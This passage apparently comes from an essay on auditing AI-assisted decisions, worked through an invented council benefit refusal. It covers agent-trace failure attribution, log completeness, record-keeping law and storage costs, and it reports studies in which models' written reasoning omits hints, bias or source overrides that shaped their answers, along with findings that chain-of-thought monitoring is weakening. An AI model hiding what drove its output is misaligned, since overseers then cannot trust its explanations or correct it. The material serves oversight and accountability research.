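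The reported accuracy of specialised methods varies widely. *FALAT* (2026) named the exact step in 46% of one set of traces and 29% of another, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34% across several benchmarks. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a program that found the step 82% of the time on unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar agent software, the program found it 49.0% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always named the last step (49.4%).

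That crude rule did even better in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), where naming the last step, without reading the trace, was right 67% to 96% of the time. It did so well because most of the agents had given up while the task was still achievable, and the people labelling the data had marked giving up at or near the end. When the researchers replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had made success impossible, they could confirm one in only 66 (11%). Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

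A reviewer may therefore be looking for a decisive step that does not exist. The manual, the search, the model and the officer all contributed to the refusal of 12 May, and which of them was decisive depends on the question the reviewer must answer.

### When an AI summarises the log

A busy reviewer will be tempted to have a model summarise the log, but that summary is another AI output about the claimant. It has its own prompt and model version, and it may leave something out. The claimant can object to it just as she could object to the assistant's summary in May.

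Such a summary is hard to check. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a model searched agents' logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and the researchers then examined a sample of the flagged logs by hand. That check can show how many of the flags were correct, but finding what the model missed requires reading unflagged logs. A keyword search is no substitute for that reading. In the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, a keyword scan missed 77% of 65 unsafe actions.

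An overview can also repeat the log's mistakes in a more convincing form. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

A reviewer can still use a model to suggest where to look, but the finding should rest on the original passage. If the reviewer relied on the model's summary or the prompt that produced it, the file should include both.

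### The case for keeping everything

One objection to trimming a record is that nobody knows in advance what the dispute will be about. The organisation chooses which details to discard, but somebody else bears the loss if a later complaint depends on them. Stohl and colleagues also support this objection, pointing out that minutes which leave out the discussion make it impossible to reconstruct how a meeting reached its decision, whether or not anybody intended that.

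*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) supports the objection with figures. In 72% of the failed runs it examined, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it, so about 63% of all the failures involved evidence that was present and ignored. A council that kept only the material its assistant had relied on would discard this kind of evidence, such as the bank letter of 12 May, which described £2,500 as compensation and which nobody used.

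Short labels lose information too. In the same study, 44 runs had the label "incorrect verification", meaning that a check had passed work it should have rejected. Sixteen of those failures began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabrication, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misreading and two with a faulty brief. The label alone does not distinguish these causes, which need different repairs.

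This is a strong argument for keeping detail, within the limits of expense and privacy, but not for making a reviewer read all of it. The people in the experiments made mistakes with the material they were shown, and stored material can't distract a reviewer who doesn't see it. The usual answer is therefore to decide separately what to keep and what to show.

### Four layers for one refusal

The council could divide its record of the refusal like this.

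| Layer | What it holds for 12 May | Who opens it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant's page** | The decision, the figures, the rule and its edition, the assumption that compensation counts, the assistant's part, how to object, and a list of what else the council holds | The claimant, with the decision |
| **Reviewer's file** | Claim form, bank letter, full prompt with retrieved passages and memory notes, summary, the officer's edits, final letter | The reviewer, and the claimant on request |
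| **Shared configuration** | Model version, standing instructions, template, search settings, thresholds, every edition of the manual, and the date and author of each change | The reviewer, through version numbers in the file |
| **Sealed material** | Other claimants' data, the supplier's trade secrets, security settings | A reviewer from outside the benefits team, on a stated ground |

The claimant's page adds two lists to the letter she could argue with. The first lists the assumptions, because that format did best in the second browser study. The second lists what other information exists. Stohl and colleagues note that people cannot ask for information if they do not know anybody has it, and without this list the council could hide an awkward item by never mentioning it.

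A reviewer who starts from a short, well-written page may skim the file because they feel they already know what is in it. Stohl and colleagues describe the same effect in organisations that brief an audience first and publish the full material later. The reviewer should therefore read the objection and the bank letter before the council's account of them.

Sharing the configuration keeps the files short. If the manual has 400 pages and the council has decided 2,000 claims since 1 April, putting a copy in every file would take 800,000 pages. The council can instead keep one copy of each edition and cite it by number in each file. If somebody overwrites the March edition, every file that cites it refers to text that no longer exists. The retrieved passages have to stay in the individual file, since the search may return different ones for each claim.

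The sealed layer follows the approach to trade secrets and other people's data in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. The council should record who opened the seal, when, and on what grounds.

*SecondChance* (2026) offers a little evidence that a limited file can be enough for people to answer fixed questions consistently. Two people independently reviewed ten conversations in which an agent had tried to correct an error. Each used only a fixed packet containing the conversation, the tool results and the agent's policy, and answered the same six questions, with "Unsure" allowed. They agreed on all 60 answers. Both reviewers had co-written the paper. The packet also told them what the error was, so the result does not show that they could find an unknown error in such a file.

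### When to stop reading

The reviewer still has to decide how many layers down to read. A workable rule is to base that decision on the ground of challenge. The reviewer writes the objection as a question and notes which answers would lead to different outcomes. Before opening another item, the reviewer asks whether anything it might plausibly contain could change the answer or the remedy, and stops reading when no unopened item could. If the only evidence that could change the answer no longer exists, the reviewer records the question as unsettled and notes who should have kept that evidence.

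This differs from the materiality test, which covers anything that could have changed the decision. An item can be material to the decision but irrelevant to the objection under review.

The claimant's objection of 9 June depends on whether the rule cited in the letter still applied on 12 May. The manual's history shows that the rule ended on 31 March, and the bank letter confirms the £2,500. With these three items, the reviewer can stop and award the benefit, because the model's version and temperature setting have no bearing on whether the rule was in force.

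An internal investigator instead needs to find out how the old rule got into the letter and whether it could happen again. The prompt contains the March paragraph, but in the worked example, replacing that paragraph did not always remove the old rule, so the investigator also has to check the shared configuration.

### An objection the first page did not foresee

Suppose that in July, with her benefit restored, the claimant phones the council about something else. The person who answers mentions a note on her file about undeclared savings. The claimant has never hidden any savings, and she objects that the council had a false allegation against her on file when it refused her claim. Her page from May does not mention the allegation, which was not among the council's stated reasons for the refusal.

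To assess the objection, the reviewer asks whether the assistant or the officer had the allegation on 12 May, and whether it is true.

| Item | Could it change an answer? | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Full prompt** | Yes, because it contains whatever the assistant received | A line from the assistant's memory: "has under-declared savings before" |
| **Origin of the memory note** (sealed) | Yes, because it may show whom the note is about | An officer saved it in February while working on the claim of another woman with the same name |
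| **Summary and the officer's edits** | Yes, because they may show whether the allegation reached him | Neither mentions it |
| **Temperature, template, search settings** | No | Left unopened |

The reviewer can find that the allegation was in the prompt and that it was false. The council deletes the note, corrects the claimant's file and checks whether the assistant loaded the same note into any other claim. The claimant learns that the note belonged to somebody else, but isn't told who that person is.

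Unless the software logged what the officer opened, the reviewer can't tell whether he saw the note on another screen and read the claimant's file less generously as a result. If the claimant also argued that the note had caused the refusal, the reviewer would need more detail, including the settings and the model version, to run the request with and without the note.

The rule passes this test only because the council had kept more records than it expected to need. If it had saved only the decision letter, the manual's history and the bank letter, which were enough for the June complaint, the reviewer could not have established what the assistant had received about her in May. An organisation can therefore safely limit what reviewers read only if it keeps much more than that.

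The rule's weak point is the word "plausibly". A reviewer who doesn't realise that an assistant might carry notes from one claim to another will see no reason to open the prompt. The list on the claimant's page helps because she or her adviser can ask for an item by name, and the reviewer must then open it or give a reason for refusing. The council can also estimate how often the rule fails by choosing some closed reviews at random and having a second person read everything in them. If 59 of these second readings produce no changed finding, the council can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%, by the same arithmetic as for re-runs.

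## Whether logs and explanations show what shaped the output

A reviewer who opens the right documents can still reach the wrong finding if one of them is untrue. Suppose the internal investigator asks the council's assistant why it cited the old rule, and the assistant replies that it followed the manual's guidance on compensation. The reply fits the events of 12 May, but the assistant could have given the same reply if the rule had come from its training. A chart of the most influential inputs, a log that looks complete and a note from the benefits officer can mislead in the same way.

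### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. Nobody can establish that just by reading the text, so researchers add a known influence and test for it. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

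In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures and the results of a similar test on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer. The hints included statements that a Stanford professor favoured an option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from a stolen answer key. Worded hints like these changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

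How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier conversation, which they mentioned least, only 35.5% of the time. This is worrying for assistants with a memory, because a note from an earlier session resembles that supposed conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. One of Young's two methods accepted any mention of the hint and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. The other asked a model whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 98.9% and the second 68.3%. A chain of thought can evidently mention a professor's opinion and present the conclusion as the model's own. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit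 hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Each question was also run only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have been due to chance.

The council may not have the model's working at all. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol through their providers' services, without access to their working. A council renting such a model would be in the same position. In Young's tests, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the working but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keyword counts are rough, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

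Models also fail to mention influences on their decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on applications for loans, jobs and university places. The study's software proposes features that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish, and writes two versions of each application that differ in that feature. Chance should flip about as many decisions one way as the other, so a clear imbalance is evidence that the feature had an influence. The software then checks how often the model's written reasoning cites the feature as a reason when the decision flips.

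In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model didn't cite religion in either answer. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Someone who read only the refusal would see a sensible remark about debt and have no reason to ask about religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. Each version was run only once, so chance may explain an individual flip, but it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

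Some reasoning may never appear in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another, although the extra text contained no working to check. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stick to a source document. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without mentioning it in its working, which discussed the document's structure instead. If the assistant followed a rule learned in training instead of the current manual, its working might not mention that either.

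Newer models do not clearly solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying a change to the input that would reverse their own decision, but that guiding them with a rationale made their explanations more human-like and less faithful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures of faithfulness do not suit explanations that models write about themselves.

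A reviewer can use a model's account to decide what to test. If the March paragraph appears in the assistant's account, the council can replace that paragraph and see whether the output changes. But the reviewer learns almost nothing about whether a memory note mattered from its absence in the account.

### What feature attributions compute

A model that scores people usually outputs no explanation, so one has to be computed separately. Attribution methods do this by estimating each input's contribution to the score. Górski criticises these estimates. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes small changes to the person's data, collects the model's score for each variation and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation.

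In an invented example, a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.60. An applicant who earns £30,000 and wants to borrow £10,000 scores 0.44, so the lender refuses her. LIME would normally try many variations, but four are enough to show the method.

| | Borrowing £9,000 | Borrowing £11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Earning £28,000** | 0.38 | 0.42 |
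| **Earning £32,000** | 0.46 | 0.50 |

An extra £4,000 of income raises the score by 0.08, so income gets a weight of 0.02 per £1,000. An extra £2,000 of borrowing raises it by 0.04, which is also 0.02 per £1,000. The applicant objects to the second weight, because asking for more money should not make her a safer borrower.

Freiesleben, Meding and König analyse this kind of objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They grant that the applicant is right about borrowing. If the weighted sum fits the scores closely, the model must then be wrong somewhere near her case. But the true chance of repayment might average 0.46 for the smaller loan and 0.42 for the larger one, the reverse of the model's averages. All of these figures are below 0.60, so the lender would still refuse her if the model were corrected.

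Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about two other methods, counterfactuals and anchors. A counterfactual may show that a very similar person would get the opposite result. That seems unfair if similar people should get similar treatment, but a lender may have good reason to accept an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old. An anchor is a set of conditions, such as a low income and a short job history, that almost always keeps the result the same for nearby cases. An applicant may think her good salary should have been enough for approval, whatever the anchor contains. Even when such intuitions are correct, the proof shows only that the model gets some nearby case wrong, which may not be the applicant's own.

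They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The lender recorded a debt that the applicant does not have, and the corrected figure changes the result.
- **Overruling evidence.** Facts outside the model's data settle the matter, as when a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts of her essay.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender could have trained other models with the same data and the same care, and they disagree about the applicant.

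The third kind gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her whichever decision is correct, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. This assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

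This argument is convincing for the disputes it covers, but it deliberately leaves out objections to the decision-maker's standards. If an attribution suggests that a model relied on ethnic origin, an applicant may have a legal complaint even if the model predicted her repayment correctly. The attribution would not prove the complaint, but it would justify a closer investigation. In the benefit case, the claimant can ignore attributions because the correct figure for her countable savings reverses the refusal.

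### Whether the log is complete

A log can fail by omitting an action or by recording too little about it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for each failure. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that are present for each recorded action. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. The action counts towards coverage, but nobody can reconstruct it from the log.

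Suppose the council had kept a poorer log of 12 May, and a reviewer needed four fields for each action: the time, the request, the result and the version of whatever supplied the result.

| What the assistant did | In the log? | Surviving fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Searched the manual** | Yes | 2 of 4 (time and query, but no passages or edition) |
| **Looked up the payment history** | Yes | 4 of 4 |
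| **Loaded a note from memory** | No | |
| **Wrote the summary** | Yes | 4 of 4 |

Coverage is three actions out of four, or 75%, and fidelity averages 83%, but the log lacks the March edition and the false note about undeclared savings, the two items the claimant's objections depend on. Nian and colleagues point out that a single missing field can make a whole class of questions undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

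Calculating coverage also requires knowing about actions the log omits. A reviewer with only this log would count three actions, find all three recorded and report 100% coverage.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem cannot be solved within the log. The council claims that the assistant received nothing about the claimant beyond what the log lists. In one possible version of 12 May, the assistant receives the claim form, the bank letter and the March paragraph, and the log lists all three. In another, it also receives the memory note, but the log leaves the note out. The council's claim is true only in the first version, but the log is identical in both.

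A reviewer who reads only the log must give the same verdict whether the log omits the note or there was no note. The claim is false in the first case and true in the second, so the only sound verdict is that the log cannot settle it. The proof relies on the generous assumption that a party under audit may leave events out of its log but never invents any.

Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to prove. An authentic screenshot of the memory note in the prompt would show that the council was wrong. Accurate entries, however many there were, would not show that it was right unless some independent record would have revealed an omission.

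Signatures and hash chains do not fill this gap, because they protect only entries that were written to the log. In Zhao's invented case, a firm's signed log passes every check and lists three emails from its AI agent, while the mail server lists four. The server record does not show whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The experiment did not measure how often real logs are incomplete.

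### A filter that did not match its description

An accurate log can mislead a reviewer who interprets it using inaccurate documentation. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found this problem in CASCADE, a filter they had built. CASCADE screens text for hidden malicious instructions and then allows it, refers it to a person or blocks it. They first posted an evaluation in April 2026. A later version compares 5,000 individual decisions with the published description and corrects several of their earlier statements.

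According to the description, the filter refers a text to a person when its combined risk score reaches 0.36 and blocks it at 0.49. With its optional language-model review switched off, the filter blocked 51 texts. Only 24 of these blocks came from the 0.49 rule, and all 24 were among the first 48 texts. The code contained a warm-up period with different thresholds, which the description did not mention. The filter blocked twelve malicious texts early on but referred identical copies to a person later.

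The other 27 blocks came from a component designed to check replies for leaked passwords and similar secrets, but the software ran it on the first 100 characters of each incoming text. Of the 27 texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. For all 27 blocks, the log recorded the reason as a score below the threshold for referral, the same reason it recorded for texts the filter had allowed.

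The components named in the documentation also differed from those in use. The documented rule engine flagged 2,216 of the texts when it ran alone, but the filter used a different one, which flagged 3,707. The released files contained four possible values for the referral threshold. The deployment files, which a reader would be most likely to trust, gave 0.42, but clusters in the logged scores showed that the system used 0.36. The log did not include the combined score that decided each case, so nobody can check individual decisions against either threshold.

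CASCADE is one research system and does not decide claims about people, so these findings do not show how common such mismatches are. They do show that someone who objects that her case narrowly missed a threshold could be given a threshold that was not in force and a score that did not decide her case, by an organisation that believed both were correct. The two researchers found the discrepancies because they had the code, the inputs and every decision record, and an outside reviewer with only the documentation would have found none of them.

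### What the officer says he did

In June the council asks the benefits officer to explain the refusal. He writes that he read the file, considered the claimant's savings and applied the manual.

The two-version argument also applies to the officer's statement. He could have written it after reading the bank letter and misapplying the rule, or after copying the assistant's paragraph without opening the file. A box he ticked on 12 May to confirm that he had reviewed the evidence would not show which happened. Zhao likewise argues that a logged approval of an agent's action shows that somebody confirmed something from a particular account, but not what that person understood.

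Other traces can narrow the possibilities. If a complete access log shows that nobody opened the bank letter before the refusal, the officer did not read it in the case software that day. If he had the letter open for two minutes, he may or may not have noticed the line about compensation. The matching paragraph in the decision letter is good evidence that he copied the assistant's words, whatever he later wrote about his reasons.

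The council can also adapt the planted-hint test to its staff. It could give several officers the same test claim, give half of them a summary that cites an expired rule, and ask everyone for a decision with reasons. If the officers with the bad summary refuse the claim more often but rarely mention the summary in their notes, the council will know that its notes are a poor record of what its officers rely on, although it still won't know what this officer did on 12 May.

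### Evidence that is harder to get wrong

One remedy is a second record kept by someone other than the party under audit. In the benefit case, the supplier's server could store a hash of every prompt it receives from the council. If the hash of the council's saved prompt matches, the file contains exactly the text that the council's software sent. If a memory note were missing from the file, the hashes would differ. The match would not cover instructions that the supplier added afterwards, and the supplier is only partly independent because it has its own interest in the dispute. But an omission would go unnoticed only if both organisations made or concealed the same mistake.

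Intervention tests, which change one item and count how often the outcome changes, don't depend on anybody's account of what happened. They can show that the March paragraph influenced the summary even if the assistant's explanation contradicts this. But the re-runs use the saved prompt, so if it lacks the memory note, the test cannot reveal the note's influence. The tests therefore work best together with the supplier's hash, which confirms the prompt that the re-runs use.

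A more radical remedy is to take the decision away from the language model and give it to explicit rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe such a system, made by their company, Aethis. A language model reads the legislation and drafts rules in a formal language, with a reference to the source clause for each one. Experts write test cases that the rules must pass. Conventional software then applies the rules to each person's data. For the claimant, the April rule would look something like this:

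savings − injury compensation > £10,000 → refuse (source: manual, April edition)

The software would return £9,000 rather than a refusal. The rule it cites is the one that produced the result, whereas a language model's explanation is additional generated text that may or may not describe what caused the output.

Explicit rules also handle exceptions consistently. One test used an invented law under which pilots need 500 hours of flying and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in all three runs. Most such failures were gone by April, although the model's name had not changed.

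The rule engine answered all 225 of the company's own scenarios correctly, but that result follows from the design, because the scenarios check the engine against the same formal rules it applies. A better test is a set of 949 cases from nine legal tasks that other researchers devised, where the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models.

Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the software applies its rules correctly, not that it found every relevant source or that the language model translated the sources properly. If the March manual were still in the collection, the engine could consistently refuse every affected claimant and accurately cite an expired rule. Somebody, or another model, must also read the bank letter and enter £2,500 as compensation. The references need checking too, because when the language model fails to give a valid one, the software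 uses the most similar passage it finds, which is partly a guess about where the rule came from. The approach suits a savings limit much better than a judgement about how many days of nursing care a patient needs.

Software that applies explicit rules has a further advantage when a refusal has several independent grounds, because it can check every ground and list all those that the claim fails. Suppose the claimant had also failed to prove that she rents her flat. A letter that mentioned only her savings would be true, but correcting the savings figure would not get her the benefit. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that any single reason fails in such cases. It also cites research in which evaluators detected incomplete justifications at a rate close to chance.

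### What each kind of evidence can settle

Applied to the benefit case, the evidence supports different findings.

| Evidence | What a reviewer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant's own explanation** | Which items are worth testing | Whether those items, or others it omits, affected the summary |
| **Feature attributions, for a scoring model** | Which data sway the scores of similar people | Whether this person's result was wrong |
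| **The council's log** | That the council recorded certain events, which it will find hard to deny later | Whether other events are missing |
| **A saved prompt that matches the supplier's hash** | What the council's software sent to the model | Which items in it mattered, and whether the officer read the result |
| **Repeated runs with one item changed** | How often that item changes the cited rule | The effect of anything that nobody saved |
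| **An executed rule with its source** | Which rule and figures produced the result | Whether the rule was current and the figures were right |
| **The officer's later statement** | How the council now defends the refusal | Whether those were his reasons on 12 May |

Some objections will remain impossible to settle. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information, but does not answer. In the benefit case, there is a good argument that the council should bear it if the log cannot rule out that the assistant received a false allegation, because only the council could have arranged a second record beforehand.

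## Who holds the records and what keeping them costs

The council would have needed another company's help to arrange a second record. Its "supplier" may well be three companies: a vendor that sells the case software, a model provider that trained the language model and rents it out, and a cloud host that owns the machines the model runs on.

### One button, four organisations

When the benefits officer pressed "summarise" on 12 May, the vendor's software assembled the prompt and sent it to the model provider's service, which ran on the host's machines. The summary came back by the same route. Each step could leave evidence with a different organisation.

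| | Evidence it is likely to hold | What it owes the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| **Council** | Claim form, bank letter, decision letter, editions of the manual, the officer's notes | Reasons for the refusal and a review of it |
| **Software vendor** | Assembled prompt, retrieved passages, memory notes, templates, search settings, which documents the officer opened, the date it changed models | Nothing directly, but it must help the council |
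| **Model provider** | The prompt as it arrived, sampling settings, its own filters, the differences between model versions | Nothing directly, but it must help the vendor that hired it |
| **Cloud host** | Times of requests, the machines that handled them, backups of the vendor's data | Nothing directly |

The council made the decision, so it owes the claimant an answer. She has no contract with the other three. Under data protection law they would normally be processors, companies that handle her data on the council's behalf and have to help it respond to her. (The position can differ when an outside company's output effectively makes the decision, as in the SCHUFA case.)

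The council can settle her June objection without outside help, because its own manual shows when the rule ended. It needs the vendor's help to find out how the March paragraph got into the prompt. Only the model provider could investigate whether the May model had also learned the old rule in training, and the council has no contract with that provider.

Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe this as a general problem in the EU. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, they argue that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. Such a log would not contain the March paragraph.

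### What common toolkits record

Solozobov's pilot study of May 2026 compared sample traces from six agent toolkits by checking them for seven items: the inputs, the rule applied, who was operating the agent, what the agent was authorised to do, the model's reasoning, the action taken and the state of affairs afterwards. A complete item scored one point and a partial item half a point.

| Toolkit | Completeness | Missing or partial, apart from the reasoning |
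|---|---|---|
| **AWS Bedrock Agents** | 85.7% | Nothing |
| **OpenAI Agents** | 85.7% | Nothing |
| **LangSmith** | 71.4% | State afterwards |
| **Anthropic Claude tool use** | 71.4% | Rule applied |
| **OpenTelemetry with Google Vertex** | 42.9% | Rule applied, authority, state afterwards |
| **Model Context Protocol** | 42.9% | Rule applied, operator; inputs and state afterwards only partial |

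All six traces contained the action, but none contained the model's reasoning in a form that an outsider could inspect. The missing reasoning may matter less, since a model's written account is weak evidence of what shaped its answer. Three traces also lacked the rule the agent applied, which is more serious because the claimant's objection depends on it. LangSmith and Claude tool use have the same total score, but only the LangSmith trace would have shown a reviewer the rule.

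Solozobov's figures cannot support a ranking of the toolkits because they come from one annotator and one worked example per toolkit. The examples came with his own software as demonstrations and contained placeholder data instead of records from real use. The Bedrock example scored a point for the rule only because its author had included a step that named a policy, "refund-policy-v3". A real deployment might record more or less than the example. He plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per toolkit.

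The pilot's few examples are enough to support the narrower conclusion that a toolkit can produce a detailed trace without including the rule. A council that buys software "with full tracing" should therefore ask to see the trace of one decision and check whether the rule is there.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to log individual uses of a system. If the council were in the EU, its assistant might count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act can exempt tools that only do preparatory work, and the vendor might argue that summarizing is only preparatory.

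The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. Article 12 does not mention settling an individual's dispute. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. It does not expressly require a council to save prompts or retrieved passages.

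Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so if the logs are on the vendor's servers and the council cannot access them, the council may not have to keep any.

Under Article 18, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but that documentation describes the system, not its individual uses. Years later, an investigator could read how the assistant was supposed to work but have no record of what it did on 12 May.

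These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment.

Canada's rules for financial institutions concern models more than individual decisions. *Guideline E-23*, from the financial regulator OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models, including those bought from vendors. It expects fuller documentation for riskier models. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, with retired models listed for as long as the institutions consider reasonable. A bank could comply by keeping a good description of a retired model and still have no record of the data it received about a particular borrower.

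In the United States, the three federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the model-risk guidance they issued on 17 April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, they did so because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

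Despite the exclusion, examiners ask banks about AI governance and vendor risk in every routine examination, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). On 4 November, following an executive order, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that does address generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework's 16 components include documentation, auditability and vendor risk. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

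The OCC framework suggests stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences, and gives internal drafting assistance as an example of a use that can present less risk. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the council's assistant was also a drafting aid, and its summary led to a woman losing her benefit. An organisation that bases its logging on a tool's official purpose will keep too few records when staff rely on the tool for more than that.

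Under *Statement 4* of Australia's AI standard for government agencies, agencies must provide "end-to-end auditability", the ability to trace and inspect a system's decisions and processes. Their logs may include the system version, changes to the system, who made them, on what authority and why. These records would help to trace an unauthorised instruction, but none of them is mandatory. Agencies may also turn the logging of inputs and outputs on or off, and the statement gives no retention period.

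### Whether six months is long enough

Of these rules, only the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, which is six months. The table compares that period with the time people have to start various claims, including some to which the Act does not apply.

| Claim | Time limit | Would a six-month log last? |
|---|---|---|
| **Housing benefit appeal, Great Britain** | One month | Yes |
| **Judicial review, England and Wales** | Three months at most | Yes |
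| **Late housing benefit appeal** | Up to 13 months, with a good reason | No |
| **Credit discrimination, United States** | Five years | No |
| **Breach of contract, England and Wales** | Six years | No |

Even before AI, the duty to keep records could end before the right to sue did. American lenders generally have to keep consumers' credit applications for 25 months, although a borrower has five years to sue for discrimination.

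A time limit also covers only the start of a dispute, and the dispute can then run for years, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did. Patterns, too, take time to appear. If a tenants' charity noticed in November that the council had been counting compensation as savings, the logs of refusals made in early April could already be gone.

Other companies may delete their copies much sooner. If the model provider keeps prompts for 30 days, for example, it would delete the prompt of 12 May on 11 June, two days after the claimant complained. The council should therefore tell every company in the chain, as soon as a complaint arrives, to stop deleting material about that claim and similar ones. If there is no complaint, the council can keep the record until the last realistic date for bringing a claim, rather than defaulting to the legal minimum of six months.

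### The costs of keeping records

Storage is seldom the obstacle. Suppose each record takes up 50 kilobytes, which is roughly 8,000 words of plain text, and an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day:

50 KB × 10,000 × 365 = 182,500,000 KB ≈ 183 GB a year

An ordinary laptop could hold a year of these records, and storing them would cost less than £4 a month at an assumed 2p per gigabyte a month. Agents produce longer records. The average web research trace in the TRAIL benchmark takes up a little over one megabyte, assuming four characters per token. At ten thousand traces a day, a year's records would take up about 4,200 GB and cost roughly £84 a month to store.

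Audio, video and sensor data can be much larger. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data in minutes. It also notes that logging can slow down a system that has to respond immediately.

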